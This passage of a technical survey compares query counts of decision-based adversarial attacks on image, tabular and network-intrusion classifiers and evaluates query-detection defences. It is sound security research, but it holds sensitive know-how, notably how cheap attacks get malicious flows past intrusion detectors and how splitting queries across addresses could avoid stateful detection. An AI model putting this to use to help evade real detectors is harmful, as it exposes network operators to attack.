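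Query counts also leave out the use of surrogate models, which is a larger omission. Of the decision-based attacks in *BlackboxBench*, CISA had the highest success rate and the lowest mean query count in all four combinations of targeted or untargeted attacks with L2 or L-infinity distance. CISA uses a surrogate to approximate the gradient, and its query count covers only queries to the target. The count accurately reflects what the target's owner would see, but an attacker without a surrogate could not reproduce the result.

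Itzhakev and colleagues report that their transfer attacks on tabular classifiers use a single query. Before that query, they trained a surrogate on as many rows as the target's training set, between 3,320 and 62,848 depending on the dataset. They also trained models to rank the features by importance, and all this training took about 240 seconds. They assumed that the attacker already had labelled data. An attacker who had to obtain 3,320 labels from the target would need 3,320 queries before the first attack, but could then reuse the surrogate for many attacks.

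Reporting a single query per attack also leaves out failed attempts. On a dataset of Twitter users labelled as hateful or not, between 2.8% and 86.7% of the examples that fooled the surrogate also fooled the target, depending on the classifier and on how the attack chose features. If each attempt uses one query and succeeds with probability p, each success takes an average of 1/p queries, which here is between 1.2 and 36.

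The feature rankings in that experiment required no queries to the target because they came from the attacker's own models. An attacker could instead rank features by changing them one at a time and submitting each altered row to the target, which would take at least 115 queries for a row with 115 features. A count that starts after the ranking would leave out those queries.

Studies of tabular data sometimes report iterations, which are easy to mistake for queries. An iteration may take a single query in RayS but a hundred or more in HopSkipJump. In Itzhakev and colleagues' experiments, 50 iterations of HopSkipJump took about 120,000 queries. Converting iterations to queries requires knowing the attack's settings.

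### How settings and stopping rules change the count

Those 120,000 queries came almost entirely from the settings. Itzhakev and colleagues gave HopSkipJump 500 probes in the first round, five times as many as Chen and colleagues used, and a limit of 50 rounds. The number of probes grows with the square root of the round number, so the probes alone should come to

500 × (√1 + √2 + ... + √50) ≈ 119,500.

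The attack used an average of 119,231 to 121,633 queries against four kinds of classifier on the Twitter data and a dataset of intensive-care patients. It evidently ran for all 50 rounds in nearly every case, however easy or hard the row was. Starting with 100 probes would have reduced the total to about 24,000 with the same classifiers.

The Boundary Attack averaged only about 300 queries on the same Twitter data. HopSkipJump, which was designed to be more efficient, used about four hundred times as many. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the Boundary Attack followed its own stopping rule and generally ended further from the original rows. HopSkipJump may have needed only a small fraction of its queries to get as close as the Boundary Attack did, but the experiment does not show how many.

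A default setting can also make an attack stop too early. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, attacked fraud detectors using the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. A fraud detector gives each transaction a risk score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold, which is usually far below 0.5 because fraud is rare. The library's attacks used a default threshold of 0.5. If the detector's threshold were 0.1, an attack would count an altered transaction with a score of 0.3 as a success and stop, even though the detector would still flag it.

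The first results were poor. Cartella and colleagues changed the attacks to use the detector's real threshold, improved how they chose starting points, and made other modifications, eventually achieving a 100% success rate. Using the wrong threshold would also have made query counts too low, since the attack could stop before reaching the detector's real decision boundary.

Even the number of queries per success depends on when the attacker gives up. In the example with five images, it is 2,500 with a budget of 500 queries, 2,250 with a budget of 1,000, 2,500 with a budget of 2,000 and 3,375 with a budget of 5,000. An attacker who needs only one success, on any image, should therefore abandon an image after 1,000 queries. Hansen warns in *coco bbob*, a set of slides on COCO, that the rule for ending unsuccessful runs can be critical. A study that reports the number of queries per success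 should also state its budget.

### Comparisons between unequal attacks

In their survey of attacks on image classifiers, Suya and colleagues found that papers often compare a new attack with older ones that had less information. They tested one such claim about score-based attacks. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF had reported that this attack, which gets its search directions from surrogate models, was better than the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates.

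Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They first attacked the surrogates and tried the resulting images on the target, then ran the ordinary Square Attack only on the images that had failed. The results reversed the paper's conclusion:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square Attack, without surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
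| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack, after trying transfer | 100% | 117 |

The mean of 117 queries probably does not describe a typical image. If the images that failed to transfer took the Square Attack's usual 2,317 queries, they were only about one in twenty, and the rest took one query each. This is another reason to prefer a whole curve to an average.

A second test compared two decision-based attacks, RayS and BayesOpt. BayesOpt chooses each query using a statistical model fitted to the results of earlier queries, which requires a lot of local computation. The paper that introduced BayesOpt had not compared it with RayS, although RayS had appeared at the same conference a year earlier. Against the same image classifier, BayesOpt succeeded on more images when few queries were allowed, but RayS succeeded on many more in the same computing time. Suya and colleagues recommend reporting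 both queries and running time, since either may limit an attacker.

They found a similar reversal among transfer attacks, which researchers usually compare after a fixed number of iterations on the surrogate. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 iterations, but it was nearly twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. Its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough, so stopping at 40 iterations, the convention for targeted attacks, greatly understates how often it can succeed.

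Easy tests can also hide differences between attacks. The Square Attack begins by adding random noise, and in one untargeted test this fooled the classifier on about 35% of images with the first query, before the attack had received any feedback. Nearly all transfer attacks succeed against ordinary classifiers when allowed large enough changes to the image, but against a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, the success rates of the best and worst transfer attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluations include targeted attacks, smaller perturbation limits and more robust classifiers.

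Their experiments used only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the exact rankings may not hold elsewhere. Averages over larger samples seem more stable. When Zheng and colleagues drew five sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the success rates and mean query counts barely changed from one set to the next, although results for individual pictures varied widely. Neither study tested tables or network traffic. The problem of unequal information can arise with any kind of data, but the attack that performs best on images may not perform best on tables.

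### When counts from different kinds of data are comparable

HopSkipJump took a median of 1,752 queries to bring the median L2 distance down to 10 on ImageNet pictures in the experiments of Debenedetti and colleagues. It averaged about 120,000 queries on the Twitter data. The first figure is the number of queries needed to reach a set distance, while the second is mostly the number needed to complete 50 rounds. The two figures therefore don't show that a row with 115 features is almost 70 times harder to attack than a photograph with 150,528 numbers.

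The attack's goal is the hardest part to match between experiments. Even on the same images and classifier, HopSkipJump's median number of queries rose from 1,752 to 3,591 when Debenedetti and colleagues changed the goal to an L-infinity distance of 8/255. No formula can convert either distance limit into an equivalent change to tabular data such as a loan application.

COCO partly solves this problem by setting targets according to how far existing algorithms get with a given number of evaluations. For attacks, a researcher could find the median distance that HopSkipJump reaches after 1,000 queries on each dataset, then count the queries that RayS needs to reach it. This would show whether RayS has the same advantage on tables as on images, but not whether attacks need fewer queries on tables than on images, because HopSkipJump's count is fixed at 1,000 for both.

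To compare the number of queries that different kinds of data require, the goal has to come from outside the attack. Two counts are comparable if they meet these conditions:

- Both attackers see only labels and have the same outside help, including surrogate models, training data and examples to start from.
- Both attacks have to produce a feasible example that would serve the attacker's purpose, with a limit on changes that people who know each domain consider equally strict. Both are targeted or both are untargeted, and any difference in the number of classes is stated.
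- Both counts run from the first query sent to the target until the attack first meets its goal, and include finding a starting point, ranking features and checking repaired examples. If flagged queries cost the attacker more, both studies also count those separately.
- Both studies use the same statistic and the same query budget, and treat failures in the same way. Publishing the whole success curve makes this easier, because readers can then choose the budget themselves.
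- The researchers have put similar effort into tuning the attack for each kind of data. Identical settings are not enough, since a probe length that works for 150,528 numbers may be useless for 20.
- Both studies select their inputs in the same way. Itzhakev and colleagues attacked only rows that the target and the surrogate had both classified correctly, which excluded between 9% and 31% of the test rows, depending on the dataset.

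## How many queries do attacks on image classifiers need?

Between 2017 and 2026, the typical cost of a decision-based attack on an ImageNet picture fell from more than 100,000 queries to a few dozen, though part of the drop comes from looser goals. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, in *SurFree*, put the original figure nearer a million queries for one image. When Debenedetti and colleagues reran the early attacks against a ResNet-50, the medians were much lower:

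| Attack | Goal | Median queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT | L2 distance of 10 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 distance of 10 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 distance of 10 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 distance of 10 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity distance of 8/255 | 3,591 |
| RayS | L-infinity distance of 8/255 | 328 |

The Boundary Attack's 4,555 queries are consistent with the older figures because the goal here is looser. The attack can find much smaller perturbations if it keeps running.

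All of these attacks date from 2017 to 2020. Later researchers working on L2 attacks mostly looked for better ways to estimate a direction than those of Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* compares many of the resulting attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the mean L2 distance in untargeted attacks on two classifiers. Inception-v4 is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the picture, and Swin is a transformer, which relates different parts of the picture to each other.

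| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT in a subspace | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
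| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Inception-v4 takes larger pictures than Swin, so the same L2 distance means a fainter change there.

### Searching fewer dimensions

A random direction in 150,528 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the one that matters, so each probe in HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT yields very little. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, worked out how little. If Sign-OPT sends q probes in perpendicular directions in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between its estimate and the true gradient averages about

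√(2q / (πd)).

With 200 probes and 150,528 dimensions, the average cosine is 0.029, where 1 would be a perfect estimate and 0 a useless one. This corresponds to an angle of more than 88 degrees.

QEBA, published in 2020, is a version of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from a subspace, such as the space of smooth, low-frequency patterns. For a subspace with 9,408 dimensions, the size of a 56 × 56 colour picture, the formula gives an agreement of 0.116, four times the figure for the full space. However, this only measures agreement with the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace. A random subspace of that size would contain about a quarter of the gradient's length, which would cancel the gain. The method works on photographs because neighbouring pixels often need to change together, so smooth patterns capture more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same size would.

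Searching in a subspace greatly reduces the number of queries needed. On Inception-v4, QEBA got closer to the original image in 2,000 queries than HopSkipJump did in 6,000 (mean distance 17.92). On Swin, QEBA did slightly better with 4,000 queries than HopSkipJump did with 6,000. The two ARS-OPT rows show the subspace's effect more clearly because they differ only in the subspace, which roughly halves the distance at both query budgets.

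Maho and colleagues point out that the closest adversarial example may lie outside the subspace, so a very long attack restricted to it can end further from the original image than an unrestricted one. The table shows no sign of this at 10,000 queries.

Columns in a table have no low frequencies. An attacker with sample rows could look for groups of columns that tend to vary together and search only those combinations, but this would help only if the combinations also captured a disproportionately large part of the gradient.

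### Assuming a flat boundary

HopSkipJump uses at least 100 queries per round for probes that bring it no closer to the original image. SurFree does not estimate gradients. It assumes that the decision boundary is nearly flat close to the current point and uses geometry to choose the next point to try.

Suppose the current point lies on the boundary at distance D from the original. SurFree picks a random direction at right angles to the line between them. The line and the new direction define a plane, and the attack tries points in that plane at an angle θ from the line and a distance of

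D cos θ

from the original. If the boundary is straight in this plane, these points have the best chance of fooling the classifier for a given reduction in distance. Maho and colleagues tried angles of 30, 20 and 10 degrees on both sides of the line, so a useless direction takes six queries. If D is 40 and a point at 20 degrees works, the distance falls to 37.6. A binary search then looks for a larger angle that also works. This is valid because, with a straight boundary, every smaller angle on the same side must work too.

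SurFree makes faster progress early on, beating HopSkipJump at 2,000 queries on both classifiers in the table, but it is behind at 10,000. On Inception-v4 the two are about level at 4,000 queries, with distances of 26.35 and 26.31. Once the easy reductions in distance are gone, most random directions reduce it very little, and HopSkipJump's estimated direction is worth the queries needed to estimate it.

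The geometry applies to any numerical features, including a table's. Maho and colleagues drew directions from the raw pixels for handwritten digits, but for ImageNet they used low-frequency patterns that imitate the picture's content. Tables have no equivalent of these patterns. The flatness assumption also suits neural networks better than decision trees, whose boundaries are flat pieces that meet at right angles.

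### Borrowing directions from surrogates

An attacker can compute a surrogate's gradient without querying the target, but has to determine how reliable it is. Prior-OPT, the attack by Ma and colleagues, first combines the labels from Sign-OPT's random probes into one direction. It then uses distance searches on the target to measure how quickly the boundary gets closer along that direction and along each surrogate's gradient. It weights the directions accordingly, so a misleading surrogate gets little weight.

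If α is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, and α is small, the expected squared cosine of the combined estimate is about

α² + 2q/(πd).

In the earlier example, a surrogate with α = 0.1 raises the typical cosine from 0.029 to 0.104, even though its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the target's.

How much surrogate models help depends on which ones the attack uses. Against ResNet-101, using the closely related ResNet-50 as the only surrogate reduced the mean distance at 2,000 queries from 21.2 to 7.1. Against Swin, the same surrogate reduced it only from 53.4 to 39.4. Adding a second surrogate, a transformer like Swin, reduced it to 18.0, and using five surrogates reduced it to 12.1.

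A poorly matched surrogate can make the attack worse. Against ViT, another transformer, Prior-OPT with only ResNet-50 as a surrogate was ahead of Sign-OPT at 2,000 queries but behind at 10,000, with a mean distance of 5.2 to Sign-OPT's 4.6. By then, the extra distance searches probably used more queries than the surrogate saved. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4 with one surrogate, Prior-OPT also led early but had fallen behind by 20,000 queries.

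This method doesn't depend on pixels, so it could work on tabular data if the attacker has enough of it to train a surrogate with usable gradients.

### Adding momentum

ARS-OPT, an accelerated ray search from December 2025, adds momentum to Sign-OPT. It uses earlier updates to predict where the search is heading and estimates the gradient there instead of at the current direction. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* proves that, in an idealised version, the gap to the best possible distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the distance to the boundary, as a function of direction, is shaped like a smooth bowl with no false minima, which may not hold for real classifiers.

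Momentum alone gives uneven gains in practice. After 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks, ARS-OPT's images were slightly further from the originals than Sign-OPT's on Inception-v4, but clearly closer on Swin. Momentum helped most in targeted attacks, which start far from the original. After 20,000 queries in targeted attacks on Swin, the mean distance was 6.96 for ARS-OPT and 19.95 for Sign-OPT.

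Momentum also combines well with surrogates. PARS-OPT, which uses both, beats Prior-OPT in every column of the table. However, in targeted attacks on Swin, ARS-OPT in a subspace did better without surrogates than with them.

Attacks could apply momentum to numerical columns in a table if a small change in direction usually produces a small change in distance. Categorical columns and the abrupt steps of decision trees make that condition less likely to hold.

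### Comparing directions without measuring them

Later L-infinity attacks build on RayS. *ADBA* avoids most of RayS's ten-query binary searches. It makes two candidate directions by flipping the signs in one of two neighbouring blocks for each, then tests both at the best distance found so far. If neither candidate fools the classifier, the attack drops both. If only one does, the attack keeps it without locating its boundary exactly. If both do, the attack tries other distances until only one works.

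The ADBA-md variant chooses each new distance so that a candidate's boundary is equally likely to lie on either side of it. If the two candidates are independent, exactly one of them works with probability 1/2, so separating them takes two attempts on average, or four queries. The measured average was between 3.4 and 3.9 queries on six classifiers.

Against ResNet-50 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, ADBA-md needed a median of 273 queries and a mean of 686, compared with 721 and 1,244 for RayS. HopSkipJump's mean was similar to RayS's, at 1,220 queries, but it succeeded on only 12.7% of the images, compared with 98.8% for RayS. If every failed run used all 10,000 allowed queries, HopSkipJump needed about 70,000 queries per success and RayS about 1,400.

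The comparison itself would work on a table. The blocks are the problem, as they are for RayS.

### Starting from a better direction

RayS and ADBA start by raising every colour value together, which brightens the picture. With a ResNet-50, the median L-infinity distance to the boundary in these starting directions was between 0.34 and 0.53, so the attacks must reduce it greatly to reach 0.05. DPAttack, which *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* introduced in January 2026, starts in a direction where the median distance is only 0.069.

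The attack generates this direction without using any queries. It cuts the picture into small squares, breaks each square down into patterns from coarse to fine, and measures how much each pattern varies across the picture. It then generates random noise with the patterns in the same proportions and keeps only the sign of each change. The reasoning is that classifiers tend to be most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in ordinary pictures. For brightness, which affects classifiers more than colour does, the correlation between variation and sensitivity was 0.81 on a vision transformer but only 0.03 on ResNet-50. The starting direction still works well on ResNet-50, so this correlation can't fully explain why it works.

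DPAttack then flips signs much as ADBA does, but in groups that follow the noise pattern instead of fixed halves and quarters. With 8 × 8 pixel squares, this reduces about 150,000 numbers to about 11,000 units.

With these groups, the direction is guaranteed to match, on average, at least as many signs of the true gradient as it would with fixed blocks, after any number of queries. This theoretical guarantee assumes that the gradient's signs come in coherent patches and that the starting direction already agrees with them slightly. It does not limit the number of queries that any particular image might need.

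These are the success rates on 200 ImageNet pictures against ResNet-50, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05:

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a budget of 5,000 queries, the median number used was 263 for RayS, 102 for ADBA and 39 for DPAttack. The means were 522, 249 and 180. DPAttack's relative advantage over ADBA is much smaller in the mean than in the median because a good start lets the attack succeed quickly on easy images but helps less on hard ones.

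The newer experiment's medians for RayS and ADBA are well under half of those in *ADBA*, although both experiments used a ResNet-50 and the same distance limit. Query budgets cannot explain the difference, because RayS succeeded on every picture within 5,000 queries in the newer experiment but failed on 1.2% within 10,000 in the older one. The pictures or the trained ResNet-50s must have differed in difficulty. A ratio between attacks in one experiment is safer to quote than a query count because it is more stable. RayS needed 2.2 to 2.6 times as many queries as ADBA in both experiments, depending on the variant.

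DPAttack also needed few queries against four commercial image-labelling services. It succeeded on 75% to 100% of the pictures under the same distance limit, with medians of 21 to 23 queries. ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83%.

DPAttack would be the hardest of these attacks to transfer to tabular data. It derives both its starting direction and its groups from patterns across neighbouring pixels, and a table row, such as a loan application, has no coarse or fine patterns to copy.

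### Using a general-purpose optimiser

*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, by Duwe, Münz and Hoos, introduces DACES, an attack based on CMA-ES, a standard method for optimising functions whose formula is unknown. CMA-ES draws a population of candidates at random, keeps the better ones, and adjusts the distribution from which it draws the next generation. DACES ranks altered pictures by distance from the original and heavily penalises any that the classifier still labels correctly.

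Checking a typical population of 23 candidates in every generation would use too many queries. While the population is far from the boundary, DACES checks only the candidate closest to the original and assumes that the others are also misclassified. Once the classifier labels that candidate correctly, the attack checks about six candidates, and near the boundary it checks all of them. This allows 80% more generations on the same query budget.

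Duwe and colleagues scored each attack by the area under its curve of distance against query count over the first 30,000 queries, so a lower score is better. On ImageNet, DACES had the best average score over seven classifiers, at 146,325. HopSkipJump, the best of the older attacks, averaged 186,050. On CIFAR-100, which has much smaller images, DACES had a worse average than HopSkipJump and CGBA, an attack that searches along semicircles.

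The DACES optimiser would need little adaptation for numerical columns in tabular data. On ImageNet, DACES searches for a small perturbation, such as 16 × 16 pixels, and enlarges it to fit the image. Only the enlargement is specific to images, and DACES omits it on CIFAR-100. Categorical columns and rules that link columns would still need separate treatment.

### Which pictures and classifiers cost more

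Zheng and colleagues found that pictures far from the decision boundary need many queries whichever attack is used. Other pictures need many queries only with particular attacks. Duwe and colleagues calculated the average L2 distance an attacker could achieve by choosing the best of five attacks for each ImageNet picture. It was 1.44 with all five attacks and 2.26 without DACES, so the other four evidently did badly on many pictures that DACES handled well.

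Zheng and colleagues also compared five classifiers under untargeted L-infinity attacks, dividing the mean number of queries by the success rate. By this measure, most attacks needed more queries against ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, than against the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception-v3 sometimes required as many as the modern pair. They attribute the difference to the shape of the decision boundary. When they mapped the predicted labels on flat slices through the input space, the older networks had small, fragmented regions and the newer ones had larger, continuous regions. An input in a fragmented region is usually close to a boundary. The slices are suggestive, but each covers only two of more than 150,000 dimensions.

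Other experiments give different rankings. ADBA-md needed a mean of 629 queries against a vision transformer, 686 against ResNet-50 and 198 against VGG-19. In the experiments by Duwe and colleagues, DACES scored about twice as badly on a vision transformer as on ResNet-50, whereas CGBA scored more than three times better on the transformer. VGG networks are consistently easy to attack in these results, but whether a transformer is harder to attack than a ResNet depends on the method.

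A classifier's training can affect how many queries an attack needs more than its architecture does. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data to help the classifier resist them. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on about half of the ImageNet pictures against an adversarially trained network, compared with more than 95% against the ordinary ResNet-50.

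## How many queries do attacks on network-traffic classifiers need?

In the most detailed experiment on network traffic, Zhang and colleagues found that different attacks averaged from 357 to 94,905 queries for each malicious flow that got past the detector. Most of these averages are higher than for photographs, although a flow has only a few dozen features. The largest counts for the best-known attacks mostly reflect how long the attacks ran rather than how hard the detectors were to fool. A 2025 attack that sends real packets needed 1,000 to 2,000 queries in total, after which it could disguise further flows without feedback.

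### From packets to flow features

A program such as CICFlowMeter turns each connection into a row of about 80 numbers, called flow features, and the classifier receives only this row. The features include the mean, shortest and longest gaps between packets, the bytes per second, and the number of packets carrying each control flag.

The sender chooses when to send packets, how large to make them and whether to add extra ones. But many of the columns describe replies from the victim's machine, which the sender can influence only indirectly. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) lists further obstacles: time, bytes and packet counts depend on one another, port numbers and flags have fixed meanings, and a long delay may look suspicious.

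Take an invented flow in which the sender transmits five packets, one every 10 milliseconds. The table compares an attack that edits one number in the row with two ways of actually delaying the packets:

| Feature | Original | Edit the row | Delay the last packet | Lengthen every gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean gap (ms) | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Shortest gap (ms) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Longest gap (ms) | 10 | 10 | 18 | 12 |
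| Standard deviation of gaps (ms) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Duration (ms) | 40 | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| Packets per second | 125 | 125 | 104 | 104 |

No flow can match the edited row, because the row's mean gap is longer than its longest gap. A sender who wants a mean of 12 milliseconds has to add 8 milliseconds of delay, which changes several other features too. The classifier might label the edited row "benign" and both real flows "malicious". An attacker who finds a row that fools the model still has to find packets that produce that row, or one close to it, and send them to see whether they pass.

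The usual distance limits also make less sense for network traffic. A small change to a photograph leaves it looking the same to a person, but a malicious flow doesn't need to resemble the original. *PLAA* (2026) argues that obeying the network protocol matters more than staying close to the original traffic. The modified flow must also still carry out its attack, which the distance between two feature rows doesn't measure.

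### The TIKI-TAKA experiment

TIKI-TAKA is Zhang and colleagues' framework for testing attacks and defences. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset from a test network in which 50 machines attacked 420 computers and 30 servers. The dataset contains 16.8 million flows, 16% of them malicious, and covers 14 types of attack.

Three neural networks were trained on 65 features, and each distinguished malicious from benign flows with 98.7% accuracy. They were a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer; a convolutional network (CNN); and C-LSTM, which combined convolutional layers with layers designed for sequences.

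The attacks could alter 22 features. Zhang and colleagues describe these as time-based, but only 16 measure gaps between packets or periods of activity and idleness. The other six measure bytes and packets at the start of the flow or in parts of it. An altered row counted as a success only if the detector labelled it benign and it obeyed these rules:

- No feature changes by more than 20% of its original value.
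- The mean of a group of features, plus or minus the standard deviation, stays between the group's minimum and maximum.
- Every feature keeps its sign.
- If a group's standard deviation is zero, its mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on each of 50,000 malicious flows, using the original implementations and the Foolbox library. The attacks were Pointwise, OPT, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Natural Evolution Strategies (NES). NES estimates a gradient from random samples around the input and has a version for label-only access.

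They repeated the experiment with detectors that name the type of attack, choosing among the 14 types and "benign". The attacker still needs the label "benign", so the attack becomes a targeted one. The table gives averages over the three detectors:

| Attack | Success, benign or malicious | Mean queries | Success, 14 types or benign | Mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise | 30.9% | 357 | 27.3% | 239 |
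| OPT | 26.1% | 9,496 | 24.9% | 5,821 |
| Boundary Attack | 30.2% | 29,793 | 19.1% | 20,365 |
| HopSkipJump | 30.5% | 54,093 | 23.7% | 42,227 |
| NES | 16.7% | 94,905 | 17.2% | 87,303 |

The query counts cover only successful attacks. If each attack's failed runs used as many queries as its successful ones, Pointwise needed about 1,150 queries per success in the two-class task, and HopSkipJump needed about 177,000.

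In the two-class task, success depended much more on the type of traffic than on the attack. Against the MLP, every attack except NES succeeded on about 40% of botnet flows, 56% of infiltration flows and 68% of flows from the flooding tool HOIC, but almost none from Hulk, another flooding tool. These similar rates across attacks suggest that each found nearly all the flows that could evade the MLP under the rules. Success also depended on the detector, since fewer than 1% of botnet flows got past the CNN.

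The rules are only a rough test of whether a flow could exist. They would reject both delayed flows in the invented example, although both could exist. Delaying the last packet gives a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4, and 12 − 4 is less than the shortest gap of 10, which the rules forbid. Lengthening every gap breaks the rule about standard deviations of zero.

The rules also allow some impossible rows. The detectors used packets per second and the gaps between packets across both directions, but the attacks left these unchanged even when they altered the gaps between the sender's packets. The mismatch was usually small because the sender's gaps changed by only about 2% on average. Some of the byte and packet features changed much more. For example, the number of packets sent in each part of the flow changed by an average of 11.5%. Seven of the 22 features described the victim's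 replies. A real sender's success rate might therefore be higher or lower than 31%.

### What the 150-fold gap measures

HopSkipJump used about 150 times as many queries as Pointwise in the two-class task and succeeded on almost the same share of flows. HopSkipJump's query counts closely follow a fixed schedule, so we can't conclude from this ratio that Pointwise finds adversarial flows 150 times faster.

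Some successes needed no attack. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the flows that still got through after they added defences had taken one query, because the detector had already labelled the original flow benign. This happened mainly with infiltration traffic, which comes from a compromised machine inside the network.

Infiltration flows made up 10.4% of the sample, and HopSkipJump succeeded on about 56% of them against each detector. If each of these successes also took one query before the defences, removing them from the average gives the average number of queries for the other flows. The last row is for a combined detector, which lets a flow through only if all three networks label it benign.

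| Detector | Mean queries reported | Infiltration's share of successes | Mean on other flows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP | 56,824 | 16% | 67,900 |
| CNN | 48,671 | 29% | 68,400 |
| C-LSTM | 56,786 | 16% | 67,900 |
| Combined | 34,986 | 48% | 67,100 |

With the standard settings, 100 rounds of HopSkipJump use about 67,100 queries for probes, plus a few per round for searches and steps. All four estimates are close to that total, so HopSkipJump evidently ran for about 100 rounds on nearly every flow that was not already misclassified, whichever detector it attacked. A single run that Zhang and colleagues plotted separately took 35,215 queries, which matches 64 rounds. The same correction gives nearly constant counts for the Boundary Attack, between 37,300 and 38,100 queries for the three individual detectors.

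Pointwise stops when it cannot improve further. Resetting 22 features takes at most 253 queries. Foolbox's version then runs a short binary search on each feature that it could not reset. If Zhang and colleagues built on that version, these searches and finding a starting point probably account for the rest of the 357 queries.

HopSkipJump spends its later rounds reducing the total distance from the original, but an altered flow only had to satisfy the rules and may have done so long before the attack ended. The first five rounds use about 840 probes, so if five rounds were enough, HopSkipJump would have needed two or three times as many queries as Pointwise, rather than 150 times as many. Checking this would require recording the query at which the altered flow first both fooled the detector and obeyed every rule.

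The result does show that Pointwise can find an acceptable row in a few hundred queries. Pointwise also changed the 22 features by an average of 0.44%, compared with 3.22% for HopSkipJump. An attack that leaves most features alone can have a low average even if it changes one feature a lot. For example, changing one feature by 9.7% and leaving the other 21 alone gives 0.44%. Still, an attacker who has to turn the row into packets might prefer a single larger change to many small ones.

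The one-query flows also explain why Pointwise needed fewer queries per success on average against the combined detector, even though that detector was harder to fool. Pointwise's success rate fell from 30.9% to 13.9%, while its mean number of queries per success fell from 357 to 207. The flows that needed one query still evaded the combined detector, so they made up a much larger share of the successes. Comparing detectors by the mean over successes would therefore make the stronger one appear easier to attack.

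An attacker could sometimes avoid the search by reusing a successful flow against another detector. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked for 22% to 90% of flows, depending on the pair of detectors and the task. For instance, 90% of the flows that fooled C-LSTM in the 14-type task also fooled the MLP.

### Detecting the queries

The attacks submit many slightly different versions of the same flow, and Zhang and colleagues built a defence that detects this pattern. The system stores up to 500 recent flows for each internet address. A small neural network, trained to place similar flows close together, converts each flow into three numbers. When a new flow arrives, the system calculates its average distance to the 200 nearest flows from the same address. If the average is below a threshold, the system treats the address as the source of an attack and can block it.

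The system needs 200 stored flows for this calculation, so it cannot detect an attack before the 201st query. It detected four of the attacks on that query. Detecting OPT took up to 208 queries because OPT begins by sending some unrelated benign flows. Pointwise used 357 queries on average, enough for the system to catch most of its runs too.

Zhang and colleagues tested this defence on detectors they had already retrained on adversarial examples. In the two-class task, the average success rate after retraining was 17.1% across the five attacks and four detectors, including the combined one. Query detection reduced it to 4.7%. In the 14-type task, the rate fell from 13.5% to 4.9%.

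Most of the remaining successes were flows that passed on the first attempt, which no query detector can stop. The experiment's design partly caused these successes. Zhang and colleagues had removed three features, including the total time between the victim's packets, because changes to a flow's timing might affect them. When they restored that feature, the detection rate for infiltration traffic rose above 97%.

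They also tested both defences on 10,000 malicious flows from CICIDS2017, an earlier dataset from the same series. Every attack failed on every type of traffic except infiltration, where four of the five attacks succeeded on 33% of flows.

These results assume that one address sends all the queries. A Pointwise attack split evenly between two addresses would need an average of about 180 queries from each, too few to trigger the system. The risk of false alarms is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found no false alarms when they simulated ordinary traffic using the training data, but a sensor that sends the same short report every minute would also produce many similar flows.

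*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* found this problem in work on images, where Blacklight, an earlier query detector, could not distinguish attacks from harmless queries that resembled one another. The paper's own detector identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on small images and 45 on ImageNet images. If a similar detector worked as quickly on network traffic, it would catch even a typical Pointwise attack long before the attack succeeded.

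### Later studies of feature rows

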